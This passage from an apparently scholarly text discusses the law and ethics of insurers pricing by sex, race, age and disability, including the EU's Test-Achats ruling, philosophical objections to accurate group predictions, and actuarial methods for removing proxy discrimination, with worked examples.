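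Congress had left most insurance regulation to the states, some of which opposed charging men and women the same rates. In his *Norris* dissent, Powell noted that California required insurers to vary some rates by sex and that New York had disapproved certain unisex rates. In 1983 Congress debated bills to ban the use of sex in all insurance pricing but did not pass them. Three decades later, Heen (2014) was still proposing a federal ban on insurance discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in *Nondiscrimination in Insurance*. State laws on race also differ in strength. *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* reports that Black people are more likely than comparable white people to have life insurance, and that this gap is the same size in states with strong anti-discrimination laws as in other states.

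Montana went furthest in restricting insurers' use of sex. In 1983 its legislature banned insurers from using sex or marital status to set premiums or benefits in any kind of insurance, starting in 1985. The legislature repealed the ban in 2021, as it can any ordinary statute. Some other states, including Massachusetts, Hawaii and, since 2019, California, exclude sex only from car insurance pricing.

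### The European directive and its exemption

In Europe, opponents of pricing by sex could appeal to a fundamental right. The EU's Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. Under Article 5(1), insurers' use of sex must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in contracts made after 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Council, which represents national governments, added this exemption to the European Commission's proposal. By 2011 every member state allowed insurers to use sex in at least one kind of insurance.

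Belgium allowed life insurers to set prices by sex. In 2008 the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the EU exemption permitting this practice was valid. An Advocate General gives the European court an independent opinion before the judges decide. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) recommended striking the exemption down.

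Juliane Kokott argued that an insurer may treat men and women differently only if it is certain that a relevant difference between them requires it, and that a difference in averages is not enough. Life expectancy depends on work, diet, smoking, exercise and much else, and she thought changing social roles had weakened the link between these factors and sex. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for them because it was easy to record. Kokott accepted that the real causes are harder to measure and verify, but she did not think convenience justified discrimination.

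She also compared sex with race. A health insurer could not use the link between skin colour and skin cancer risk to set premiums, and EU law on racial discrimination has no exemption for actuarial data. Sex, like race, is inseparable from a person and beyond their control, so Kokott saw no reason for weaker protection against sex discrimination. She noted that the directive already stopped insurers from charging women for the costs of pregnancy and maternity. Insurers therefore could not price a clear biological difference between the sexes, but the exemption let them price differences that were only statistical.

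Burger and Kokott agreed that sex stands in for many other causes of a long life. Burger thought this made sex useful when nobody could measure those causes, but Kokott thought insurers should not use it as a substitute. Her claim about changing social roles is the weakest part of her argument. Men's and women's habits can become more alike without closing the gap in life expectancy, which British annuity prices still reflected in 2010. Her comparison with race is stronger because it would apply even if that gap never closed.

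### The Court's narrower reason

The European Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) also rejected the exemption, but for a narrower reason. The directive's aim in insurance was to give men and women the same premiums and benefits, and its preamble described departures from that rule as exemptions. The Court concluded that the directive already assumed men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance. It held that an exemption governments could keep indefinitely worked against the directive's aim and was incompatible with the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers time to adjust.

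This reasoning depends on EU legislators having adopted a rule and then allowed governments to ignore it indefinitely, not on whether sex predicts claims or whether it is wrong to use sex as a substitute for behaviour. A temporary exemption might have survived, and Kokott accepted that the Council could have left insurance out of the directive. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent for refusing other predictive features. Applying it to age, for example, would first require a law that treats people of different ages as comparable.

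### What European insurers may still do

In *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2011), the European Commission interpreted the ruling as applying only to new contracts, so a policy from before the deadline could renew automatically on its old terms. Kokott had wanted existing contracts to change too, after a three-year transition. Insurers could still record customers' sex and use it to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance and estimate the cost of their whole portfolio, as long as individuals' prices did not differ as a result. They could also aim advertising at one sex. A car insurer could advertise to women, for example, but could not offer them a lower price.

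Sex could still matter in medical assessments. A family history of breast cancer has different implications for a woman and a man, so an insurer that considers that history needs to know the applicant's sex. The Commission distinguished assessing a health risk that differs between men and women from charging someone more just because she is a woman.

The guidelines also allowed features correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The insurer may not vary the premium by the driver's height or weight, since height mainly helps it guess the driver's sex.

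Many features are harder to classify. Occupation may affect how much someone drives and also reveal the person's sex, and the Commission did not explain how to separate the two effects. An insurer can defend indirect discrimination if its aim is legitimate and its means are appropriate and necessary. A court can apply that test, but an actuary cannot use it to measure how much of a factor's predictive power comes from its link with sex.

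The Commission also thought that the ruling did not affect workplace pensions, where a separate directive from 2006 allows different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justify them. On that reading, some workplace schemes in the EU may still pay women less each month, but private insurers may not. American law is nearly the reverse, since it bars employers from offering such a pension but lets private insurers sell one in most states.

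### Why insurers could keep using age and disability

The EU's Charter prohibits discrimination by age and disability in the same sentence as discrimination by race and sex. Yet according to the European Commission, EU law in 2011 did not restrict insurers' use of age or disability. A directive the Commission proposed in 2008 would have continued to allow proportionate differences in treatment based on a sound assessment of risk. The Commission reasoned that people of different ages, for instance, are not in comparable situations when they buy life insurance.

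An insurer could say the same about a man and a woman of 65, who also have different life expectancies. The legal difference is that EU legislators had chosen to treat men and women as comparable but had made no such choice about age. This explains why the law treats sex and age differently, but does not justify the difference.

Kokott offered a better reason. Everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages, so higher prices at one age need not leave anyone at a disadvantage over a lifetime. A driver who pays a surcharge at 19 can expect a lower price at 45, whereas a man who pays more because of his sex will never be charged the women's rate. The argument is weaker for people who die young or whose insurers later change their pricing rules.

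That defence does not work for disability at all, since a permanently disabled person cannot expect to move into a cheaper group. A stronger defence is that some disabilities affect the insured risk directly. A serious heart condition can shorten a person's life, so a life insurer that asks about it is not using it as a substitute for something else. This defence covers only such disabilities, so a car insurer that charged deaf drivers more would need evidence that deafness causes accidents. American law also gives insurers more freedom to use age and disability. Title VII covers neither, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 generally lets insurers classify risks in ways that state law permits.

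## Moral arguments for refusing accurate group predictions

A court can bar insurers from using sex as a factor because a statute or directive requires it to. A legislature, or an insurer deciding whether to leave out a feature the law permits, needs a moral reason. If the group averages are accurate, that reason cannot be that the insurer has its facts wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main objections: that group averages ignore the individual, that some classifications demean people, that nobody should pay for what they did not choose, and that insurers should not add to the effects of injustice.

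Four pricing practices are useful for testing these arguments. In 1881 Prudential began giving Black customers a third less life insurance for the same premium. Car insurers have often charged young men more than young women. *You want car insurance?*, an article on the British statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, reports that young men's claims per policy are twice those of young women. Car insurers also charge 19-year-olds more than 45-year-olds, and life insurers charge smokers more than non-smokers. Suppose the group average behind each practice is accurate.

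### Treating people as individuals

A careful 19-year-old driver might object that his insurer priced him as a typical young man instead of judging him as an individual. The majority in *Manhart* made a similar point about women who die young. But every prediction relies on generalisation, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer stressed in his 2003 defence of judging by group averages. The man's clean driving record, for example, suggests he is a low risk only because other drivers with similar records went on to have few accidents.

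Suppose that half of young men have a 5% chance of a claim each year and the other half have a 25% chance. Their average is 15%, and with claims of 4,000 the fair price is 600, as in the earlier example. The insurer cannot tell the two kinds of driver apart, but the safer ones are more likely to go three years without a claim. Among men who do so, the average chance of a claim in the next year is

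(0.95³ × 5% + 0.75³ × 25%) / (0.95³ + 0.75³) = 11.6%,

and the price falls to 464. This is still an average over a class, that of young men with three clean years. A safe driver in that class has expected claims of 200 and pays more than twice as much.

Schanze argues in *Injustice by Generalization* that any statistical classification does an injustice to the people it does not fit. The term in the title comes from the German constitutional judge Gabriele Britz. Schanze adds that charging men and women the same price does not avoid the problem, because it creates a larger class that also fits some of its members badly.

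A few inferences hold for every member of a group. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, points out that a woman cannot get prostate cancer, whereas her sex does not show how well she drives. But an insurer that could rely only on such certainties would have almost nothing on which to base its prices. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has therefore proposed a less demanding reading, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including group statistics. An insurer that considers a man's sex along with his record would pass this test, and one that refused to consider his sex might fail it.

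The American legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson has tried to say what is left of the complaint. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases it on autonomy, and Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, later applied the idea to American constitutional law. His argument has four steps:

1. People matter as individuals because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect, choose and so shape their own lives.
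2. Respecting a person's autonomy requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which that person has shaped their life, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
3. Someone who judges a person only by a group average, when such evidence is available, ignores those choices.
4. Judging a person in this way is therefore disrespectful, even if the average is accurate.

Eidelson compares ignoring how people have shaped their own lives to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. This wrong can also involve traits other than race or sex. A licensing board commits it by rejecting an applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. By the same reasoning, a life insurer wrongs a man if it charges him smoker rates ten years after he quit.

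The word "only" in the third step greatly limits the argument. On this account, Prudential disrespected a Black applicant by ignoring his sober habits and safe job. But the argument would not apply if Prudential had asked about his habits and job, given them proper weight, and then added a surcharge for his race. Eidelson accepts that respect for individuality may require a decision-maker to include certain facts, but never to exclude true and relevant ones.

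Treating someone as an individual sometimes requires attention to race. Eidelson describes an exercise by the legal scholars Devon Carbado and Cheryl Harris, who adapted a college applicant's personal statement from Barack Obama's memoir and then deleted every reference to race. The story no longer made sense, and a reader could not have understood the applicant's choices.

The argument is also weakest for new drivers, for whom group averages are most useful to insurers. If an 18-year-old has no driving record, an insurer that relies on his age and sex may not be ignoring any evidence about him. If it could cheaply record his braking and speed, it would have to give that evidence weight, but it could still use his age and sex.

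### Classifications that demean

Deborah Hellman, an American legal philosopher, locates the wrong in what a classification expresses. She set out this view in her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, and its core is as follows:

1. All people have equal moral worth, and it is wrong to treat anyone as having less.
2. Whether a practice treats people as having less worth depends on what it expresses in its society, given the history and standing of the group. The decision-maker's intentions do not settle the matter.
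3. Some classifications, such as higher prices for Black customers in a country with a history of slavery and segregation, express lesser worth.
4. Using such a classification is therefore wrong, even if the average behind it is accurate.

This account fits Prudential's prices better than Eidelson's does. Neither asking Black customers about their habits and jobs nor using better mortality tables would have removed the insult of a racial surcharge.

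A surcharge for young men is much harder to object to on this ground. It expresses a low opinion of how young men drive, but men have no history of being treated as inferior because of their sex. Schanze holds that history, social context and derogatory attitudes determine whether a distinction is discriminatory. He thinks the European Court of Justice should have looked again at *Test-Achats* when it saw that the individual complainants were two men.

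Schanze also cites a University of St. Gallen survey of consumers in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland, in which sex and age were the least accepted of the rating factors covered. Respondents accepted price differences between men and women more readily in car insurance than in health, life or annuity insurance. Such surveys are only weak evidence of what demeans people, since many white customers in 1881 might have accepted Prudential's prices.

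Hellman (2020) writes in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that explicit classification by race or sex usually demeans people. For sex, the claim is more convincing when women pay the higher price. If a bank charged women more for loans because they earn less on average, the policy would echo a long history of treating women as financially dependent. A higher price for smokers, by contrast, may annoy them without suggesting that they matter less than other people. Age falls between these cases. Most drivers were once young drivers, and few people think less of the young, but a surcharge for drivers over 80 could express a wider contempt for the old.

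Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, because people disagree about what a practice expresses. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a case that Eidelson discusses, a prosecutor had removed Black jurors from a white defendant's trial. Justice Antonin Scalia saw no dishonour in this, reasoning that every group has its own sympathies and hostilities, but the majority answered that the removed jurors would disagree.

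Eidelson notes that the majority conflated the claim that Americans regard such a removal as an insult with the claim that it would be an insult whatever they thought. If only the first claim is true, the wrong depends on a social convention, which can change. He thinks courts that enforce a ban on this basis should do so "with regret rather than indignation", because the same ban may block efforts to help the group.

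Lippert-Rasmussen objects to explaining the wrong of discrimination as disrespect, because discrimination without disrespect can be just as bad. A Black family in the 1880s had a third less money for a funeral whether or not the pricing was disrespectful. The objection is stronger when a computer model sets the price, because customers may never learn which features it uses. Hellman's account can still apply, since a practice can demean people who don't feel demeaned. But it is harder to say what a calculation expresses when nobody outside the company has seen it.

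### Paying for what one did not choose

Advocate General Kokott argued that sex deserves strong protection partly because it is beyond a person's control. Lima Rego, who is sceptical of this argument, describes the contrast behind it: people do not choose to be born with a particular race or sex, but they do acquire a smoking habit. In full, the argument is:

1. People may fairly bear the costs of their choices, but they should not have to bear the costs of features they did not choose.
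2. Nobody chooses their race, sex, age or genes.
3. A price that rises with one of these features makes people bear its cost.
4. Such a price is therefore unfair, even if it is accurate.

The principle that insurers should ignore features people can't control forbids pricing by race and, if one sets addiction aside, allows pricing by smoking, as expected. It also rules out the surcharge for young men. But it equally rules out a surcharge for 19-year-olds of either sex, and a higher life insurance premium for someone born with a heart defect or a gene for a fatal disease. Few people would object if insurers had to ignore one of these features, but if they had to ignore all of them, life insurance premiums could reflect little besides smoking, diet and dangerous hobbies.

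A deeper difficulty is that the first premise, taken literally, rules out a single price as well as separate ones. When an insurer replaces prices of 400 and 600 with a single price of 500, each member of the lower-priced group pays 100 towards the costs of the other group, whose features they did not choose either.

Defenders can reasonably reply that everyone should share the cost of bad luck, but that principle does not show that insurers should do the sharing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Lima Rego cites, proposed a division much like Casey Rothschild's, in which taxes would pay for basic health and life insurance and insurers would price additional private cover by risk, including genetic risk.

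Lack of choice also seems to be the wrong reason for protecting some features. If a car insurer found that Catholics had more accidents and charged them more, it could not justify this by saying that Catholics can convert. Lima Rego finds the argument from lack of choice awkward even for race and sex. It suggests that being born Black or female is a misfortune that people would avoid if they could, and that they would have a weaker claim to equal treatment if they had chosen it.

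The Canadian legal philosopher Sophia Moreau has an alternative argument that does not depend on whether people chose the feature. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, she argues that wrongful discrimination often denies people a freedom they have a right to, roughly the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat features such as race or religion as drawbacks. A Black worker in the 1880s had to consider his race when he looked for a job, found a home or insured his life. A young man may have to consider his sex when he decides whether to take a job that requires a car, but in few other decisions.

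Moreau's approach therefore explains why race is a more serious case than sex in car insurance, and it also covers religion. However, she holds that people have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances, so applying her approach here requires deciding whether buying car insurance is one of them.

### Adding to an injustice

Hoffman's critics blamed poverty for the high death rate of Black Americans, but that explanation alone gave Prudential no reason to change its prices. In her later work, Hellman provides the argument they lacked, that the cause of a high risk can be a reason not to charge people more for it.

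Her main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, and leaving the abuser can make the danger worse, so an accurate life insurance premium for Amy is higher than average. Neither better data nor a rule of treating like cases alike would help her, because her risk really is higher. Hellman argues as follows:

1. Some people are at higher risk because someone has wronged them.
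2. An insurer that charges them more for this reason bases its decision on the wrong or its direct effects, and leaves them worse off still.
3. The insurer then bears some responsibility for the additional harm, even though it did not commit the original wrong.
4. It therefore has a moral reason not to charge them more.

Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She thinks other considerations can outweigh the reason to avoid it. For example, leaving a partner who is violent because he was abused as a child would compound an injustice, but she thinks the danger clearly justifies leaving. In Amy's case, she thinks the insurer should charge the average rate and spread the cost over its other customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose those customers to cheaper rivals, so she concludes that a law may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least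 some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

The argument applies directly to Black Americans whose lives segregation shortened. A life insurer that charged them more because of their shorter life expectancy would add a financial loss to the harm segregation had already done. With annuities, however, pricing by race would have paid Black pensioners more, because a person with a shorter life expectancy should get a larger monthly pension for the same money. Hellman's principle does not count against that, because it would leave the victims better off than a common rate, under which they subsidise white pensioners who live longer. Anyone who objects to race-based annuities needs a different argument, such as the one about demeaning people.

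Sex in car insurance is a similar case. Lima Rego would let insurers use a suspect feature only if they could show that the statistical pattern has an explanation unrelated to past discrimination. She doubts that men's higher rate of serious accidents would pass, because for decades men drove while women were passengers. If she is right about the history, the discrimination was against women, who pay less for car insurance. Hellman's principle would then give no reason against charging young men more, but Lima Rego's test would forbid it because the pattern came from past discrimination. Hellman's principle is more plausible here, since it is odd to protect women from the effects of discrimination by raising their premiums.

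Hellman and Lima Rego also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Hellman thinks a decision-maker should act on the best available evidence, and that the more likely it is that injustice caused a risk, the stronger the reason against pricing it. Lima Rego puts the burden of proof on insurers. The disagreement matters for life insurance and pensions because researchers have not established how much of the difference between men's and women's life expectancy is biological.

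Lippert-Rasmussen finds Hellman's principle appealing in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* but argues that her formulation needs several amendments. He adds in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some of the principle's appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality.

Congenital illness raises another doubt. Suppose a second woman has the same risk of death as Amy because she was born with a weak heart. Nobody wronged her, so charging her more compounds a misfortune rather than an injustice. Hellman leaves open whether compounding a misfortune also matters. If it does, her argument has the same problem as the argument about unchosen features, because it too applies to a large share of the risks insurers price. If it doesn't, Amy has a complaint that an equally blameless woman with the same risk lacks.

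Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees with Hellman that accurate predictions can be objectionable but focuses on their future effects. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible feature such as race. Employers start to use the feature to estimate skill, which gives members of the disadvantaged group less reason to acquire skills and makes the employers' estimate of the group's average more accurate. Social segregation concentrates the losses, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. Accurate selection tends to reproduce this pattern, and would do so even if the decision-maker could predict the future perfectly.

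Prudential's prices could have worked this way. If a Black family received less money when a parent died, the children were more likely to grow up poor, and poverty shortens lives. Unlike Hellman's objection, Eidelson's would apply even if the original difference in mortality had been due to chance. But Hellman can explain how the insurer wrongs Amy personally. Eidelson's objection concerns the effects of many such decisions on society, which one higher premium barely changes.

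The table shows whether each objection applies to the four practices.

| Practice | Ignores the individual | Demeans | Charges for something unchosen | Compounds injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in life insurance | Only if race replaces evidence about the person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex in car insurance | Only if sex replaces such evidence | Probably not | Yes | No, if women were the victims |
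| Age in car insurance | Only if age replaces such evidence | Not for young drivers | Yes, though most people pay it in turn | No |
| Smoking in life insurance | Only if the insurer ignores evidence such as quitting | No | Mostly not, though addiction limits choice | Not usually |

### Refusal on principle

An insurer that drops a feature because the data are poor will bring it back when the data improve. An insurer refuses a feature on principle if it keeps refusing after everyone agrees that the group average is accurate and knows what ignoring it will cost.

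Lima Rego gives an example from family law, *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). A Florida court had moved a white girl from her mother's custody to her father's after the mother married a Black man. Both parents were fit, but the court expected other people to stigmatise a child who grew up in a mixed-race household. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute this prediction and recognised that the child might suffer, but it reversed the judgment because the law may not give effect to private prejudice.

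None of the four arguments clearly supports refusing accurate group predictions whatever the consequences, which is a stronger position than refusing them when the consequences are known. An insurer can satisfy Eidelson's account of individuality by considering more evidence, so that account does not support leaving out a feature. The argument about unchosen features would need many exceptions before insurers could use it. Hellman says outright that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice.

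The argument about demeaning people comes closest to justifying an absolute refusal. In the earlier example, separate prices would save the cheaper group 10,000, but that saving does not make it acceptable to treat someone as a lesser person. Even this argument rules out only particular uses of a feature, not the feature itself. A doctor who considers a patient's sex when looking for ovarian cancer demeans nobody. If using race in a medical model prevented many deaths, including among Black patients, it would be hard to argue that the insult mattered more, and in that setting it might not even be an insult.

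American constitutional law, as Lima Rego explains, lets a government use a suspect classification if it has a compelling interest, tailors the measure narrowly and has no less restrictive means available. She proposes a similar test for insurers, who would also have to show that no other factor predicts the risk better, or nearly as well with less harm to equality. She expects age to pass in at least some kinds of insurance, partly because ignoring customers' age would cost insurers much more than ignoring their sex.

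A legislature can still have good reasons to make a rule without exceptions. If each insurer decided for itself when refusing a feature cost too much, the insurers willing to bear the least cost could undercut the rest, which is why Hellman thought that protecting Amy might require a law. Such a rule is easiest to defend when the reasons against using a feature are strong and giving it up costs little. Race in life insurance met both conditions by the 1960s, while age in car insurance meets neither.

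## The view that refusal must also remove proxies

If an insurer obeys a ban on pricing by sex only by deleting sex from its data, it still charges partly by sex, because proxies such as engine size remain in the model. Some people think the ban should cover this part of the price too. They argue that an insurer forbidden to charge a driver more for being a man shouldn't be allowed to charge him more for owning something that suggests he is one.

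Under this view, insurers may still use factors such as engine size. Most rating factors correlate at least slightly with sex or ethnicity, but many also predict claims for other reasons. Diabetes raises medical costs in every ethnic group, even if it is more common in some. A customer's native language, by contrast, may predict claims mostly because it indicates ethnicity. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula that keeps each permitted feature's own effect on expected claims and removes its effect as a proxy. The paper leaves the choice of protected features to society and does not argue that every insurer should apply the formula.

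### Three prices

Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, X the permitted features and D the protected one. An insurer that uses everything it knows charges the best-estimate price,

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d],

which is the average cost of customers who have permitted features x and belong to group d. An insurer that deletes D charges the unawareness price,

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Since customers with features x are a mixture of groups, this is a weighted average of the groups' best-estimate prices:

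μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x), summed over the groups d.

The weight P(d | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group d. It affects the price even if nobody at the insurer calculates or considers it, because the model averages the claims of past customers with features x, and more of those customers belonged to one group than to another.

The discrimination-free price uses weights that are the same for every customer:

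h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d).

The obvious choice for P*(d) is the group's share of all customers. The permitted features then still affect the price through μ(x, d), but not through the weights. Features that make a customer more likely to be a woman therefore cannot raise her price for that reason.

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) points out that the two prices can differ only if the permitted features carry information about the protected one and expected claims differ by the protected feature among people whose permitted features are the same. If men and women with the same car, age and driving record have the same expected claims, the two prices will be the same even if a model could predict sex from those features.

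Under some assumptions, the formula also has a causal interpretation. Suppose sex influences both whether people smoke and how much they claim, and nothing else influences both. The discrimination-free price for a smoker is then the average cost the insurer would face if all its customers smoked and the mix of men and women stayed the same. Lindholm and colleagues do not rely on this interpretation. A car insurer typically uses more than 50 features, and drawing a trustworthy causal diagram of them would be difficult.

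They also simulated 100,000 health insurance customers to see what a flexible model does without the protected feature. At first, 80% of smokers were women, and women aged 20 to 40 had childbirth costs. A neural network with access to sex correctly assigned these costs to women, regardless of smoking. A network without access to sex charged smokers more than non-smokers for childbirth. When only 20% of smokers were women, smoking instead suggested that a customer was a man, so the unawareness price understated the cost of smoking and was lower for smokers than the discrimination-free price.

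### Smoking and sex in a small portfolio

The same paper has a smaller example, with invented numbers, that readers can work through entirely by hand. Each cell shows claims divided by years of cover, then the resulting claims per year.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 = 0.241 | 4 / 24 = 0.167 | 36 / 157 = 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 = 0.214 | 48 / 301 = 0.159 | 76 / 432 = 0.176 |
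| All | 60 / 264 = 0.227 | 52 / 325 = 0.160 | 112 / 589 = 0.190 |

If every claim costs the same, these rates can serve as prices. The four rates for women and men are the best-estimate prices. An insurer that ignores sex uses the right-hand column, and charges smokers 0.229 and non-smokers 0.176. Women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers, so the smokers' price is

0.241 × 85% + 0.167 × 15% = 0.229.

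The discrimination-free price replaces these weights with the shares of women and men in the whole portfolio, 44.8% and 55.2%:

smokers: 0.241 × 44.8% + 0.167 × 55.2% = 0.200

non-smokers: 0.214 × 44.8% + 0.159 × 55.2% = 0.184.

The surcharge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016. The larger figure is hard to defend as a charge for smoking, because smoking adds only 0.027 to the claims rate among women and 0.007 among men. Most of the unawareness surcharge arises because smokers in this portfolio are mostly women, who claim more whether or not they smoke.

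The new prices bring in too little to cover claims. Smokers pay 157 × 0.200 and non-smokers pay 432 × 0.184, which comes to 110.77 before rounding, while claims are 112. Income falls short because smoking adds more to women's claims than to men's and women smoke more. If smoking added the same amount to claims for both sexes, income would match claims exactly.

An insurer can make up the shortfall by adding the same amount to every price, by raising all prices by the same percentage, or by changing the fixed weights. Charging everyone the men's rates would bring in 95.06, and charging everyone the women's rates would bring in 130.11. The weight p on the women's rates must therefore satisfy

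95.06 + 35.05p = 112,

which gives p = 48.3% instead of 44.8%. The corrected prices are 0.202 for smokers and 0.186 for non-smokers. With only two groups, just one pair of weights balances the books. With more groups there may be many, and Lindholm and colleagues suggest choosing the weights closest to the groups' actual shares. In their larger simulation the shortfall was only 0.2%.

| | Best-estimate | Unawareness | Discrimination-free | After correction |
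|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who smokes | 0.241 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Man who smokes | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Woman who does not smoke | 0.214 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Man who does not smoke | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Total income | 112 | 112 | 110.77 | 112 |
| Share paid by women | 53.6% | 47.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |

Women as a group pay less at each step up to the correction, but not every woman gains. A woman who does not smoke pays more under the discrimination-free price than under the unawareness price, because not smoking no longer makes her look like a man, and a man who smokes pays less. Women as a group still pay slightly more than their 44.8% share of the cover, because more of them smoke and the formula lets the insurer charge for smoking.

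### Pope and Sydnor's method and a German test

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published essentially the same procedure in 2011, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge. Pope and Sydnor fit a model with every feature, including the banned one, then make predictions by keeping the coefficients of the permitted features and averaging over the banned feature. Lindholm and colleagues added a probabilistic justification and the correction for lost income.

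Pope and Sydnor's method puts the banned feature into the model because a regression without it shifts some of its effect onto whatever correlates with it. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, illustrate this shift with simulated claims that depend on three factors, two of which are correlated. The coefficient on one of the correlated factors was 4.04 when the model included all three factors, and 5.24 when it left out the other correlated factor. Pope and Sydnor's method would keep the coefficient at 4.04.

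Aseervatham and his co-authors then applied the method to 37,711 liability policies from a German car insurer, each with a single policyholder. The policies date from 2011, when German insurers could still price by sex. The study therefore uses data from before the ban to simulate its effects, and it cannot show whether insurers later used other traits, such as occupation, as stand-ins for sex. It models premiums instead of claims, because the policies had produced too few claims to reconstruct the insurer's pricing. Any mistakes in the insurer's estimates therefore carry over into the results.

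Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women whose other features were the same. Between 26 and 65, men and women paid roughly the same, and women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more than comparable men. Deleting sex from the model hardly reduced its accuracy, as the correlation between predicted and actual premiums fell from 0.838 to 0.836.

For most ages, simple deletion and Pope and Sydnor's method gave almost identical prices. They differed for the youngest and oldest drivers, most of all for young women, who would pay noticeably less under simple deletion. Engine power is a likely reason. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, and no main rating factor was as strongly linked to sex at any other age. Removing proxies would therefore raise the price for many young women, because they would no longer get a discount for a small engine as a sign of their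 sex.

The test probably understates the effect of proxies, because Aseervatham and colleagues averaged over the sexes within each age group. Women held about 62% of the policies in the 21 to 25 group but only 35% of all policies. The weights on men and women therefore change with age, so age can still act as a proxy for sex. The discrimination-free price would prevent this by using the same weights at every age.

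The effects were small in this portfolio, but they could be larger in others. In a further simulation, the researchers raised the correlation between a banned feature and a permitted one to 0.6, and about 30% of the banned feature's direct effect on the price gap remained after they deleted that feature. They add that an insurer can easily strengthen proxies by letting its existing factors interact, for example by giving engine power a different effect at each age.

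### Measuring proxy discrimination

A regulator who wants to know whether proxies matter in a particular portfolio needs a number. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, count a price as free of proxy discrimination if it consists of a flat amount plus a mixture of the groups' best-estimate prices with fixed weights. They allow the flat amount because charging everyone the same cannot discriminate by proxy. For any price π(x), their measure is

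PD = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X)),

where the minimum is over the flat amount c and weights v_d that are not negative and add up to at most one. In words, the measure finds the closest price without proxy discrimination and expresses the remaining squared distance as a share of the variation in the actual price. It runs from zero to one.

In the smoking example, smokers can pay at most 0.027 more than non-smokers under any price that meets the definition, which is the difference smoking makes among women. Under the unawareness price they pay 0.053 more, so about half of that surcharge exceeds the limit. Squaring that half gives a PD of 0.25.

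The researchers applied the measure to a real car insurance portfolio from around the turn of the century, with 165,511 years of cover, 41,608 claims and five anonymised ethnic groups. The insurer, a large multinational, recorded ethnicity to monitor who bought insurance but did not use it for pricing. PD was 0.0028 for the unawareness prices, about a ninetieth of the figure in the smoking example. A low average can still hide larger effects on a few people. Proxy discrimination was greatest for drivers aged about 20 in one ethnic group. That group as a whole made 36 claims per 100 years of cover, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups. One value of an undisclosed rating factor applied to 17% of the group and to less than 2% of every other group, which made it an effective proxy for membership.

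Removing proxies did not equalise average prices. Ethnicity accounted for 6.4% of the variation in unawareness prices and still accounted for 5.3% in discrimination-free prices, because the groups also differed in permitted features that affect claims. Demographic parity, under which prices have the same distribution in every group, would require more than removing proxies.

Abootalebi and colleagues measure proxy discrimination one feature at a time. They calculate a price from two copies of the customer's features:

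ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x′).

Changing x while holding x′ fixed gives a feature's direct effect on expected claims, and changing x′ while holding x fixed gives its effect as a proxy. In the smoking example, a smoker is 54 percentage points more likely than a non-smoker to be a woman. Women cost about 0.064 more than men with the same habits, averaged across smokers and non-smokers, so the proxy effect is 0.54 × 0.064, or about 0.035, which is roughly two-thirds of the 0.053 surcharge.

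The proxy effects they found in real data were much smaller. In a car insurance portfolio from a 2015 pricing competition, women's expected claims were about a third lower than those of comparable men, but age, the factor they studied, only weakly predicted sex. When they artificially made that link ten times stronger, the proxy effects grew about tenfold, but age still mattered mainly as a predictor in its own right rather than as a proxy for sex. In a second portfolio, with about 172,600 records, they changed one feature at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The typical direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the typical proxy effect was 0.24%.

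In the second portfolio, one value of a feature lowered expected claims but also suggested that the customer was a woman, and women claimed slightly more than comparable men. Removing this proxy effect would widen the price gap between the sexes instead of narrowing it.

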